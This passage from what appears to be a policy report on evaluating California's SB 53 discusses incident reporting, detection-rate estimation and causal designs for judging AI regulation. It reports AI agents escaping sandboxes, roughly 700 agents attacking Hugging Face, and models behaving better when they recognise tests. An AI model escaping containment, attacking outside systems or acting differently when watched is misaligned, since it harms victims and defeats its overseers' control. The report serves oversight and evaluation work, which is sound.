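One of SB 53's stated aims was to tell public authorities promptly about emerging risks. The law did not require a report of the year's most prominent AI incident, an attack the state could read about in public disclosures from the victim and then the developer. The state says it learned about the 80 or more losses of control from OpenAI during an investigation in which it used a subpoena. (The Los Angeles Times dates the subpoena to September and IBTimes UK to October.) This is strong evidence that the incident-reporting duty was too narrow for its purpose, but not that OpenAI violated it.

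One of the confidential internal-use risk summaries that OpenAI must send to the Office of Emergency Services could have mentioned the agents' behaviour in May or June. Someone with access to the summaries should check this before concluding that SB 53 gave officials no warning. The office's first annual incident report, due in January 2027, probably won't settle the question because it will contain only anonymised totals.

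The case is much weaker evidence about whether SB 53 reduced risk. The law was in force and did not prevent the attack, but a law can reduce the number of attacks without preventing every one. Nobody knows how many losses of control OpenAI would have had without SB 53. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. If so, the number of incidents could rise even under a law that prevented many of them.

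The run of disclosures after July is also poor evidence of a sudden rise in incidents. Once the attack became public, developers had good reason to search their old records, and OpenAI said it was reviewing its models' activity more broadly. If a company finds 30 old incidents in one month, that month's disclosures rise because its detection has improved. Evaluators should therefore sort incidents by the date they happened. Even then, the latest months will show too few incidents, because developers have not yet found everything that happened in them. For example, a chart of incidents drawn in early July would have missed behaviour that had begun in May.

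### What a wider definition would change

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, California's November report on strengthening its AI laws, recommends widening the definition of reportable incidents and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

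A wider definition would fix the most obvious gap, but the shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. The deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so cutting it by 13 days does not reduce the time it takes to notice one. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but the behaviour had gone on for more than two months.

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, according to Engadget. They would look for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This could raise the detection rate, but the wording is narrow. California alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. That would be a loss of control, but it may not have endangered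 anyone's confidential information.

Incident counts from before and after a change in definition also can't be compared directly. Developers might file 2 reports in 2026 and 60 in 2027, after the definition widens. The state could ask them to mark which of the 60 would have met the old definition, then compare that number with the 2 from 2026. It could also ask them to apply the new definition to their 2026 logs.

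OpenAI's 80 or more incidents would be a poor starting point for such a comparison. The company disclosed them to investigators who were pressing for answers, so it probably reported a larger share of its incidents than it would in routine filings. If OpenAI filed 50 routine reports in 2027, the drop from 80 could reflect less disclosure rather than better control.

### Finding incidents without relying on the developer

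The best way to estimate the detection rate is to have someone else look for incidents. METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the week OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That makes the findings about the week fairly reliable, but the team could not estimate how many incidents OpenAI had missed in the rest of the year. To estimate that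 number, investigators would need to choose days at random from the company's full logs and search them without knowing what its staff had found.

Suppose investigators find 20 incidents on the sampled days, and the developer's records contain 8 of them. The developer's detection rate on those days was about 40 per cent. The investigators will have missed some incidents too, probably the best hidden, so the true rate is likely lower.

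A developer could also let outsiders plant simulated incidents. If they stage 40 escapes and the developer's monitoring catches 30, the detection rate for escapes of that kind is 75 per cent, give or take about 13 points. Staged incidents are biased because their designers can stage only the escapes they think of, and a real agent may find another way out.

Auditors' independence from developers also matters. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. The November recommendations suggest that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who inspects them. According to UA.News, the auditors would also give regulators unredacted findings. Either change would make an outside count of incidents more credible.

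Employees are another source of information about incidents. The November recommendations would extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could expose incidents that a company noticed but did not report. It would reveal few incidents that went unnoticed.

### Choosing a denominator

Incident counts also rise because developers use more AI. An evaluator can adjust for this by dividing incidents by agent-hours (one agent-hour is one AI agent running for one hour). Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in 2 million agent-hours one year and 60 in 6 million the next. Incidents have risen by 50%, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million agent-hours.

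Both figures are worth reporting because the rate shows whether each hour of use has become safer and the total shows how many incidents the public is exposed to. If a law aims to reduce harm, it has not clearly succeeded when the rate falls but the total keeps growing.

Agent-hours also differ in how dangerous they are. An agent that books meetings has far fewer chances to cause harm than one that practises hacking with reduced safeguards. A developer could halve its overall incident rate by adding millions of hours of harmless work, without making its hacking tests any safer. Evaluators would do better to calculate separate rates for at least internal testing, other internal use and public use. Another of the November recommendations, reported by CalMatters, would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That would give evaluators a rough denominator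 for a kind of use that worries many experts.

The numerator also needs a counting rule. About 700 agents allegedly joined the attack on Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 actions, yet Bonta counts the attack as one incident. An evaluator could defend any of these numbers, provided they use the same unit throughout. It is usually best to count linked events with a common cause as one incident, because counting agents would make a single failure look like 700. But the evaluator should also record the number of agents, so that an attack by 700 agents doesn't get the same weight as an escape by one.

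### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Evaluators can use two lists of incidents to estimate the total number of incidents, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose a developer's log contains 40 incidents and an independent list contains 25, with 10 on both. The independent list has 10 of the developer's 40, or a quarter. If it also has a quarter of all the incidents, the total is four times 25:

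40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 appear on neither.

With so few matches, chance alone could easily move the estimate, and a 95 per cent range runs from very roughly 60 to 130. Matching errors also change the estimate, which rises to 40 × 25 / 8 = 125 if an evaluator misses two of the ten shared incidents because the lists describe them differently. Outsiders can't match individual cases in an anonymised annual report, so someone with access to the original filings would have to do the matching.

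The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This will often be false, because both the developer and outsiders are more likely to notice an attack that crashes a website than one that quietly copies a file. The lists will then share too many incidents, and the estimate will be too low. If they shared 20 incidents instead of 10, the estimate would be 50 instead of 100. In the extreme case, some incidents are so well hidden that neither list could include them. If there were 60 of those, the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 160.

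The estimate can also be too high if outside researchers skip incidents that the developer has already disclosed, because too few incidents will then appear on both lists. With 4 on both, the estimate would be 250.

OpenAI's two totals can't be used this way because the 27 public incidents are presumably among the 80 or more that it disclosed to the state. If all 27 are on a list of 80, the formula gives 80 × 27 / 27 = 80, which is the length of the longer list. METR's Frontier Risk Report would be a better candidate for a second list, since it documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But if METR learned of them from the companies, the lists still wouldn't be independent. Reports from victims are more independent, because an organisation can notice an attack without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did. But they cover only incidents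 that reach an outsider, so they can't be used to estimate how many escapes end inside a developer's network.

### When nothing has happened

For catastrophes there is nothing to count. Suppose eight large developers spend a year under a law without causing one. That is 8 developer-years with no event. If each developer has a constant yearly rate of catastrophes, r, and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−8r). The highest rate that would still produce an empty record 5 per cent of the time is:

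r = ln(20) / 8 ≈ 0.37

If eight developers go a year without a catastrophe, an evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.37 a year for each developer, or three a year across all eight. That rules out only rates that hardly anyone would have believed beforehand. The real rate is almost certainly far lower, but that belief comes from other evidence.

The eight developers would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below 1 per cent a year. That would take them more than 37 years. By then the models would have little in common with those of 2026, so assuming a constant rate would make no sense.

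A lack of reports is even weaker evidence, because developers may not notice or report an event. People would notice 50 deaths, but they might not trace them to a model. Deception by a model is harder to notice because it involves hiding something from the developer. If developers detect and report only half of such incidents, a year without a report is consistent with a true rate twice as high, or about 0.75 per developer.

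### Measuring something else instead

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so evaluators need a substitute measure that should rise and fall with the risk. One option is to have independent testers try to get past a model's safeguards and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. They can publish these results but withhold their methods, which would help attackers. This measure doesn't depend on developers' willingness to report, and testers can repeat it for every new model.

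Such results can become a poor measure of risk even if everyone is honest. Suppose testers need 10 hours to defeat a model's safeguards in 2026 and 40 hours in 2027. The safeguards look four times as strong. But if real attackers now have AI tools that make them eight times as fast, they can do those 40 hours of work in 5, half the time they needed in 2026. Testers should therefore have the same tools as current attackers, and should repeat some tests with the old tools to show how much the safeguards themselves have changed.

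Developers may also train a model to resist the particular attacks in a well-known test, which can improve its score while other attacks work as well as before. Testers can detect this by holding back some attacks and comparing the model's results on those with its results on the familiar ones. A model might behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use, so some tests should be hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

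An even simpler mistake would be to test the wrong model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model that mainly drove the July attack was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Perfect safeguards on every product OpenAI sold would not have prevented the attack. Useful tests have to include internal models, under the conditions in which staff use them.

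Response times are another possible substitute, but the time from escape to shutdown is a better measure than the time to detection. California alleges that in the episode of 20 September, OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the training run automatically and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. A developer could therefore detect an escape quickly and still leave an agent free for long enough to do damage.

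Near misses can also help if they have the same causes as the catastrophes a law is meant to prevent. Frequent sandbox escapes are a plausible warning of a worse loss of control, but they help little in judging the risk that someone will use a released model to design a biological weapon, because that risk doesn't depend on containment failures. Evaluators should say which risk each substitute measure represents and never average the measures into one number.

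An evaluator can test a substitute measure, such as safeguard results, against incidents that outsiders have found. If models with stronger safeguard results cause fewer such incidents per agent-hour on similar tasks, the results probably contain some information about risk. If the results keep improving over several generations of models while the incident rate stays the same, the evaluator should stop treating them as evidence that the law is making anyone safer.

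## Estimating what would have happened without the rule

Good measurements can show that developers' safeguards or reports improved after a law took effect, but not that the law caused the improvement. To judge whether it did, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the law from something observable, such as the developer's own past or a firm that the law doesn't cover. Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can fully check. For frontier AI, most of these assumptions are doubtful, so evaluators should at least work out whether a failed assumption would make the law look more or less effective than it is.

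### The same developer before and after

A developer's own record from before the law is the easiest comparison to find, and using it holds constant most of the differences between companies. An *interrupted time series* also accounts for improvement already under way. The evaluator fits a trend to those earlier figures, extends it past the law's start date, and counts only the gap between the trend and the actual figures as the law's effect.

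In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model every six months. Its safety documents score 40, 43, 46 and 49 out of 100 before the law and 58 after it. The score after the law is 13.5 points above the earlier average of 44.5. But scores had been rising by 3 points per release, so the next one would probably have been 52 without the law, which makes the law's estimated effect 6 points.

The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the score at the same time. *Anticipation* breaks this assumption. Suppose the developer expected the law and improved its last report before the start date, so that the fourth score was 52 instead of 49. A straight line through the four scores now predicts 55 for the next release, and the estimated effect falls to 3, half its true size, because part of the law's effect has been counted as trend.

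Developers had time to prepare for SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun on 2 August, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, describes a separate compliance framework from Anthropic that repeats SB 53's wording on revisions almost verbatim and whose list of changes begins in December 2025. An evaluator who used that month as the baseline would count the document as existing practice. It is safer to end the baseline before the signing and exclude the months between the signing and the start date from the trend.

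Zhu's study also compares framework revisions published before and after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, which might make companies more open about their revisions. Zhu traced individual commitments from one version to the next and checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each material change. Under the stricter of two definitions, a change was "silent" if the account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction. By that definition, 60 per cent of material changes were silent in three revisions published before 2026 (92 of 153), compared with 67 per cent in five revisions published after the law took effect (160 of 239).

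Zhu draws no causal conclusion from this, and the detailed figures support that caution. The earlier revisions came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the later ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. For the two companies that appear in both periods, the combined share barely moved, from 61 to 63 per cent, so most of the apparent rise came from a change in which companies revised their frameworks. Anthropic's share rose from 56 to 67 per cent while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48, but one revision per company in each period is too few to distinguish a trend from chance.

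Caution is also needed because language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. In addition, the law requires companies to give a reason but not to list their changes, so a company could comply fully without mentioning most of them.

### What developers did without a law

The trend of companies publishing safety frameworks started well before SB 53. Three companies had published detailed frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Sixteen companies promised at the summit to adopt them, and by December 2025 twelve had published one, according to the 2025 edition. The number had quadrupled in about a year and a half, before California required them to publish anything. If three more companies published frameworks in 2026, that would be slower than the existing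 trend.

METR's comparison also shows which indicators still had room to improve. Eleven of the twelve frameworks already covered the security of model weights, so that count could rise by only one. An evaluator would learn more by tracking how many frameworks describe how the developer will draw out a model's full abilities in testing, so that the results don't understate the danger, because only seven did so. METR published the updated edition after Newsom signed SB 53, so the evaluator should check archived frameworks to see which items they already covered in the summer of 2025.

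The commitments AI companies made to the White House provide another baseline of voluntary behaviour. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what each company had made public by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

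Some companies may have done more than their scores suggest, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. The scores still show that voluntary pledges left a lot undone, or at least undisclosed, roughly as California's legislators complained. An evaluator could score the same companies on the same indicators again and see which scores rose.

The end of 2024 is a good baseline date because SB 53 did not yet exist. But Executive Order 14110 was still in force and the EU had already adopted its AI Act, so the baseline isn't free of regulation.

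The White House scores cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories disclose whether they acted differently because of their commitments. Comparing early and late signatories doesn't help either. The July 2023 group averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45, but signing two months earlier can hardly explain a gap that large. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Any comparison of SB 53's large developers with smaller firms will have the same problem, since their practices may have differed before the law took effect.

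The companies also said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Without SB 53, then, the commitments would have remained voluntary, and companies might have kept, improved or dropped them.

Companies made new commitments while SB 53 was in force. CSIS reports that in 2026 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. These agreements and press coverage of the Hugging Face attack gave developers reasons other than SB 53 to expand outside testing, and a time series cannot separate their effects from the law's.

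### Comparing covered firms with others

*Difference-in-differences* applies the calculation from the school speed-limit example to firms: it takes the change among those that the rule covers and subtracts the change among those that it doesn't. Suppose that covered firms' average transparency score rises from 50 to 62 while other firms' average rises from 40 to 47:

(62 − 50) − (47 − 40) = 12 − 7 = 5

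The apparent effect is 5 points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their scores would have risen by the same amount without the rule. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can test it directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the rule, but scores from earlier years provide some evidence. If covered firms had gained 6 points in the year before the rule and the others 3, covered firms were already gaining 3 points a year more than the others, so only 2 of the 5 points could be attributed to the rule.

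Trends can also diverge because a score has a maximum. A company that scores 83 out of 100 can gain at most 17 points, while one that scores 37 can gain up to 63. If the companies covered by the rule start near the top, their gains may look small compared with those of other companies, even when the rule works.

The method also assumes that the rule has no effect on the comparison group. Suppose that 4 of the other firms' 7 points came from copying the covered firms' new documents. Without the rule, the others would have gained only 3 points:

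12 − 3 = 9

The rule raised covered firms' scores by 9 points. It also raised the other firms' scores by 4 points. The first estimate subtracted this benefit, a *spillover*, and so missed almost half of the rule's effect on covered firms.

An evaluator seldom knows how much firms copied, so reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single estimate. The effect is 5 points if none of the 7 points came from copying, and 12 if all of them did. Interviews and signs of borrowing, such as identical wording, could narrow the range.

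Spillovers can also make a rule look more effective than it is. If covered firms met their new duties by hiring safety staff away from uncovered firms, the rule might lower the uncovered firms' scores. The subtraction would then add the uncovered firms' loss to the covered firms' gain.

### How worldwide compliance blurred studies of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, shows how large such spillovers can be. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and it covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before that date to six months after it. They counted the outside domains that each site contacted when its page loaded, such as advertising and analytics services, because these can collect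 data about visitors. They then estimated the sudden change in May 2018, allowing for each group's earlier trend:

| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

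Websites with no legal duty to comply also cut back, by 2.2 per cent. An evaluator who used them as the comparison group for European sites would have estimated a fall of 5.4 per cent (7.6 minus 2.2). That estimate would miss more than a quarter of the law's effect if the uncovered sites were reacting to the GDPR, but it would be the better figure if they were reacting to something else.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke in March 2018, was a plausible alternative explanation, so Peukert and colleagues looked at contacts with Facebook's domains separately. These contacts fell in most groups after the scandal but fell much more in May, when the GDPR took effect, which suggests that the GDPR mattered more. The team thought a valid control group would be hard to find, so it relied on the sudden change within each group and did not make strong causal claims.

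*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), another study of the GDPR, examined more than 27,000 leading websites. It found that the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect, and that sites facing larger potential penalties dropped more suppliers. Comparing firms by how strongly a law affects them avoids the need for an unaffected group. This assumes that, without the law, heavily and lightly exposed firms would have changed by the same amount.

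Johnson's (2023) literature review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains why spillovers were so common. The GDPR raised expectations about privacy worldwide, and international companies often found it cheaper to treat all their customers the same way. But not every company did so. Demirer and colleagues, whose work Johnson summarises, found that by the law's second year European firms' data storage on Microsoft's cloud service had fallen by 26 per cent relative to American firms'.

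AI developers probably resemble the companies that complied worldwide. Training a model to different safety standards for California and Texas is much harder than storing European and American customers' data differently, and a framework published on a website is available everywhere. Spillovers should be smaller for duties that a company can meet in one place, such as filing a report with a state office.

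The GDPR studies also had trouble measuring lasting effects. Several teams found that websites' use of outside suppliers or cookies returned to its earlier level within months. Johnson and his co-authors argued that they couldn't attribute the rebound to the law alone, because weak enforcement and the industry's own growth may have contributed. Their design supported a conclusion about one week in 2018, but not about whether the law permanently reduced data sharing, the question that mattered more to legislators.

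### Finding a comparison group for SB 53

SB 53's lighter duties still apply to frontier developers below its revenue line, so comparing them with larger developers could show only what the heavier duties add, mainly the published framework and the internal-use summaries. There are probably very few of these smaller developers, because a training run above 10^26 operations is expensive. Those that grow quickly will expect to cross the line soon and may start complying with the heavier duties early, which would make the effect of those duties harder to see.

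**Developers abroad.** SB 53 may also cover companies based abroad, and European and South Korean developers have their own laws. Chinese developers work under a different government and sell largely to different customers, so there is little reason to expect parallel trends. They can still provide a rough check, because if their safety documents improved as much as American ones in 2026, a worldwide trend would be a serious rival explanation.

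**Smaller models from the same developer.** Under SB 53, a company that trains one model above the compute threshold and another below it has to publish a transparency report only for the larger one. Comparing the two controls for the company's management, publicity and general attitude to safety. The comparison works best for duties that apply to a particular model and badly for company-wide ones, because the same safety team usually handles both models and will probably use the same template. A company could also move staff from the small model to the large one, which would exaggerate the law's effect.

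**Disclosures the law doesn't require.** An evaluator can also compare what a company discloses on subjects the law covers with what it discloses on other subjects. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so it gives a developer no reason to publish more about its water use or the pay of its data workers. Suppose a company's transparency score rises by 15 points on subjects that SB 53 covers and by 6 on subjects that no law covers. A general move towards openness would explain 6 of the 15 points, leaving 9 for SB 53 and any other rule about the same risks. This comparison requires only one company, and transparency scorecards already contain suitable items. Its weakness is that some of the 9 points may come from public attention shifting towards catastrophic risk, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

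The last two comparisons are the most promising for documents because they compare a company with itself. Neither provides much evidence about whether the company's models became safer.

### Constructing a comparison from several firms

When no single firm is a good match, an evaluator can combine several. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of uncovered firms, with weights chosen so that the average matches the covered firm's record before the rule as closely as possible.

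Suppose a covered developer scored 48 and then 56 in the two years before a rule. Firm A scored 40 and 50, and firm B scored 60 and 65. A mix of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B reproduces the covered developer's record exactly:

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 65 = 56

In the year after the rule, A scores 55 and B scores 70, so the mix scores 61. If the covered developer scores 68, the estimated effect is 7 points.

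The key assumption is that a mix of firms that tracked the developer before the rule would have kept tracking it if there had been no rule. A match over two years is weak evidence of this, because with enough firms to choose from, some mix will reproduce almost any pair of scores. A match over ten years would be much more convincing, but hardly any AI developer has published comparable safety documents for that long. The rule must also not have affected the firms in the mix, even indirectly.

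The method may fail at the start for the leading developers, because a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it. In Wang and colleagues' results, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, all scored above 66 per cent. IBM scored highest of the other ten companies, at 53 per cent, so no weighted average of those ten could match even the lowest-scoring forum member, let alone OpenAI at 83 per cent.

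Having few firms to compare also makes it harder to rule out chance. Evaluators often use a *permutation test* to check whether chance could explain a result. They treat each firm in turn as the one covered by the rule, calculate the "effect" each time, and count how many results are at least as large as the one for the firm that was actually covered.

Suppose there is one covered developer and seven comparison firms. If the rule did nothing and the covered developer is otherwise no different from the rest, it is equally likely to have the largest change, the second largest, and so on down to the eighth. It would therefore come first by chance one time in eight. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rule had no effect, cannot be lower than:

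1 / 8 = 0.125

Researchers usually require a p-value of 0.05 or less. This test could reach that only with at least 19 comparison firms, whether the covered developer gains 5 points more than the others or 50.

Having more covered firms quickly lowers the smallest possible p-value, because there are more ways to assign the labels. With three covered firms and five others, there are 56 possible assignments, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018. Zhu used a test of this size to check whether narrative accounts of a revision left more changes unmentioned than itemised lists did. Narrative accounts left out 70 per cent of changes and itemised lists left out 61 per cent, but the p-value was 0.13, so chance could easily explain the gap.

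Even a very low p-value would not prove that SB 53 caused the improvement. The test assumes that every firm was equally likely to be covered, but California deliberately chose the biggest developers. If they were already improving faster than other firms, they would rank first in the test even if the law had no effect. Random assignment would solve this problem, and regulators could use it for audits, though not for the law as a whole.

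### Rules that start at different times

When laws take effect at different dates, evaluators can also compare firms that a rule already covers with firms that it will cover later. The key assumption of this *staggered adoption* design is that, without the rule, the earlier firms would have changed in the same way as the later ones. The order in which firms come under the rule must therefore not depend on how fast they were already improving.

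*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives a clear example from a company whose programmers adopted AI coding tools at different times. The early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing the two groups directly would have made the tools look better than they were. The researchers instead compared each programmer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among programmers whose AI use had not changed.

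At each date, an evaluator should compare covered firms only with firms that the rule has not yet reached. Suppose a rule raises a firm's score by 5 points in the first year and another 5 in the second. Early firms come under it in 2026 and late firms in 2027, so both groups gain 5 points in 2027. An evaluator who used the early firms as the comparison for the late ones would conclude that the rule had no effect.

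The American laws don't suit this design well because they mostly cover the same developers, even though New York's and Illinois's start a year after California's. On 1 January 2027 a company like OpenAI will gain a second and third law, and there will be no group of similar companies still waiting for their first. The evaluator could at most look for the effect of a new duty, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

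Developers do come under SB 53 at different times, as each begins its first training run above the threshold. More companies are expected to reach that scale, so comparing developers covered earlier with those covered later may become workable in a few years. This comparison will have the same problem as comparisons involving programmers who adopted AI early. A company that has just started a much larger training run has probably also raised money, hired staff and attracted more attention from journalists, any of which could change how it handles safety.

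### The end of Executive Order 14110

Evaluators can estimate a rule's effect from its removal as well as its introduction. If Executive Order 14110 was sustaining a safety practice, that practice should have weakened after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For example, an evaluator could compare the share of new models released with published safety test results in the year before the revocation and the year after.

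The order required companies to report to the government, not to the public, which weakens the comparison. Companies could have stopped reporting to officials in February 2025 without changing what they published on their websites. The 2025 fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index isn't good evidence of the order's effect either, because most of what the index measures had nothing to do with the order.

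Other pressures could have sustained practices that would otherwise have declined once the order was revoked. The White House commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the EU's duties began less than seven months after the revocation.

A steady record after the order ended would not prove that it had achieved nothing, either. A company that hired a testing team to prepare for federal reports might keep the team after the reports ended because it had become useful in other ways. An immediate decline would be more informative than no decline, although a new administration hostile to regulation might have caused one even if the order had remained in force. The best evidence would come from something that only the order had required, such as answers to the federal survey. Only officials could compare the completeness of those answers with what companies told the government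 voluntarily afterward.

### Which effects these designs could detect

Peukert and colleagues could detect a change of 2.2 per cent because they had more than 68,000 websites in that group. SB 53's evaluators will have fewer than ten large developers. Suppose they compare five covered firms with five others, and that firms' yearly changes in score vary with a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons unrelated to the law. The standard error of the difference between the groups, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is:

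8 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 5.1

If the evaluators found an apparent effect of 5 points, the 95 per cent range would run from about −7 to 17, so the law could have been harmful, useless or very successful. The evaluation would have an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result only if the true effect were at least about 16 points. Detecting an effect of 5 points equally reliably would take about 40 firms in each group, and there aren't that many frontier developers in the world. The evaluators should publish the whole range, because "no significant effect" would sound like evidence that the law had failed.

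Better measurements would help somewhat, but they would not separate the effects of laws that cover the same firms. If EU and California laws both require a developer to assess the same risk, an evaluator can at best estimate the laws' joint effect.

| Possible effect | Most useful comparison | Could it show the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all large developers start to publish something that only SB 53 requires | Same developers before and after, with a baseline from before September 2025 | Yes, if the change is sudden |
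| Reports on catastrophic risk become much more detailed | Required against unrequired subjects in the same documents | Probably, though other rules and publicity may share the credit |
| Large models get better safety reports than small ones | Covered against uncovered models of the same developer | Only if developers don't use the same template for both |
| Average transparency rises by 5 points | Covered against uncovered firms | No, because there are too few firms |
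| The law stops developers from dropping commitments | Uncovered firms under similar competitive pressure | Only if those firms drop theirs and the law has not influenced them |
| SB 53 improves safeguards that the EU also requires | None that separates the two laws | No |
| The risk of a catastrophe falls | None | No |

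## Tracing causes when there are few firms and few events

SB 53 covers too few large developers for most statistical methods, but an evaluator can still investigate why one company made one decision. *Process tracing* tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for evidence that would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely otherwise. The evidence comes from drafts, minutes, dates and interviews, so the method doesn't need a comparison group. The claim has to be narrow, such as "Without SB 53, this developer would not have published a section on incident response by January 2026" rather than "SB 53 improved safety frameworks."

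### How process tracing works

1. State the claim and its serious rivals before reading the evidence.
2. List what each explanation predicts, including things that should be absent.
3. Rate how well each piece of evidence separates the explanations. Evidence that fits all of them equally well is worthless, however striking it looks.
4. Update the probability of each explanation.

A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that SB 53 caused a developer to add a section on incident response to its framework. If the section was already in the 2024 framework, the claim is false. If it first appeared in late 2025, the claim is still possible, but so are most other explanations.

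A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be hard to explain unless the claim were true, such as an email in which a manager orders the new section "because California requires it". Finding such an email nearly proves the claim, but not finding one is only weak evidence against it, because managers seldom write them and companies seldom release them.

Most evidence is weaker than this, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should move an evaluator's opinion. Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.5 that SB 53 caused the new section, then learns that staff began drafting it in the month after Governor Newsom signed the law. The evaluator judges that this timing had a probability of 0.9 if the law was the cause and 0.2 if it was not:

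(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the drafting had begun at some other time, the probability would have fallen to about 0.11. The inputs are judgements, so two people should set them separately, and the evaluator should show how much the result depends on them. For example, using 0.5 instead of 0.2 would give a probability of only 0.64.

Evaluators can easily count the same evidence twice. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.95, but a news story that repeats the company's own account of the timing should leave it at 0.82.

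### Did SB 53 change developers' frameworks?

If SB 53 changed the frameworks, revisions should cluster around 1 January 2026, cite the statute, and add topics or definitions found in it. If European rules were the cause, revisions should come near August 2025 or August 2026 and use the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers that wanted to reassure customers would have reason to write more about safety but little reason to cite a Californian statute. Those worried about their reputation would probably respond to bad press or a poor scorecard grade.

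Industry practice could also have shaped the law. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. A framework may therefore match SB 53 only because legislators copied the industry, so an evaluator should look at what was new in each framework after the law.

Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the versions in force at five developers before SB 53 took effect, which gives a starting point for the comparison:

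| Developer | Version before the law | Later document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 24 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 |
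| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Fuller framework by July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Fuller framework by July 2026 |

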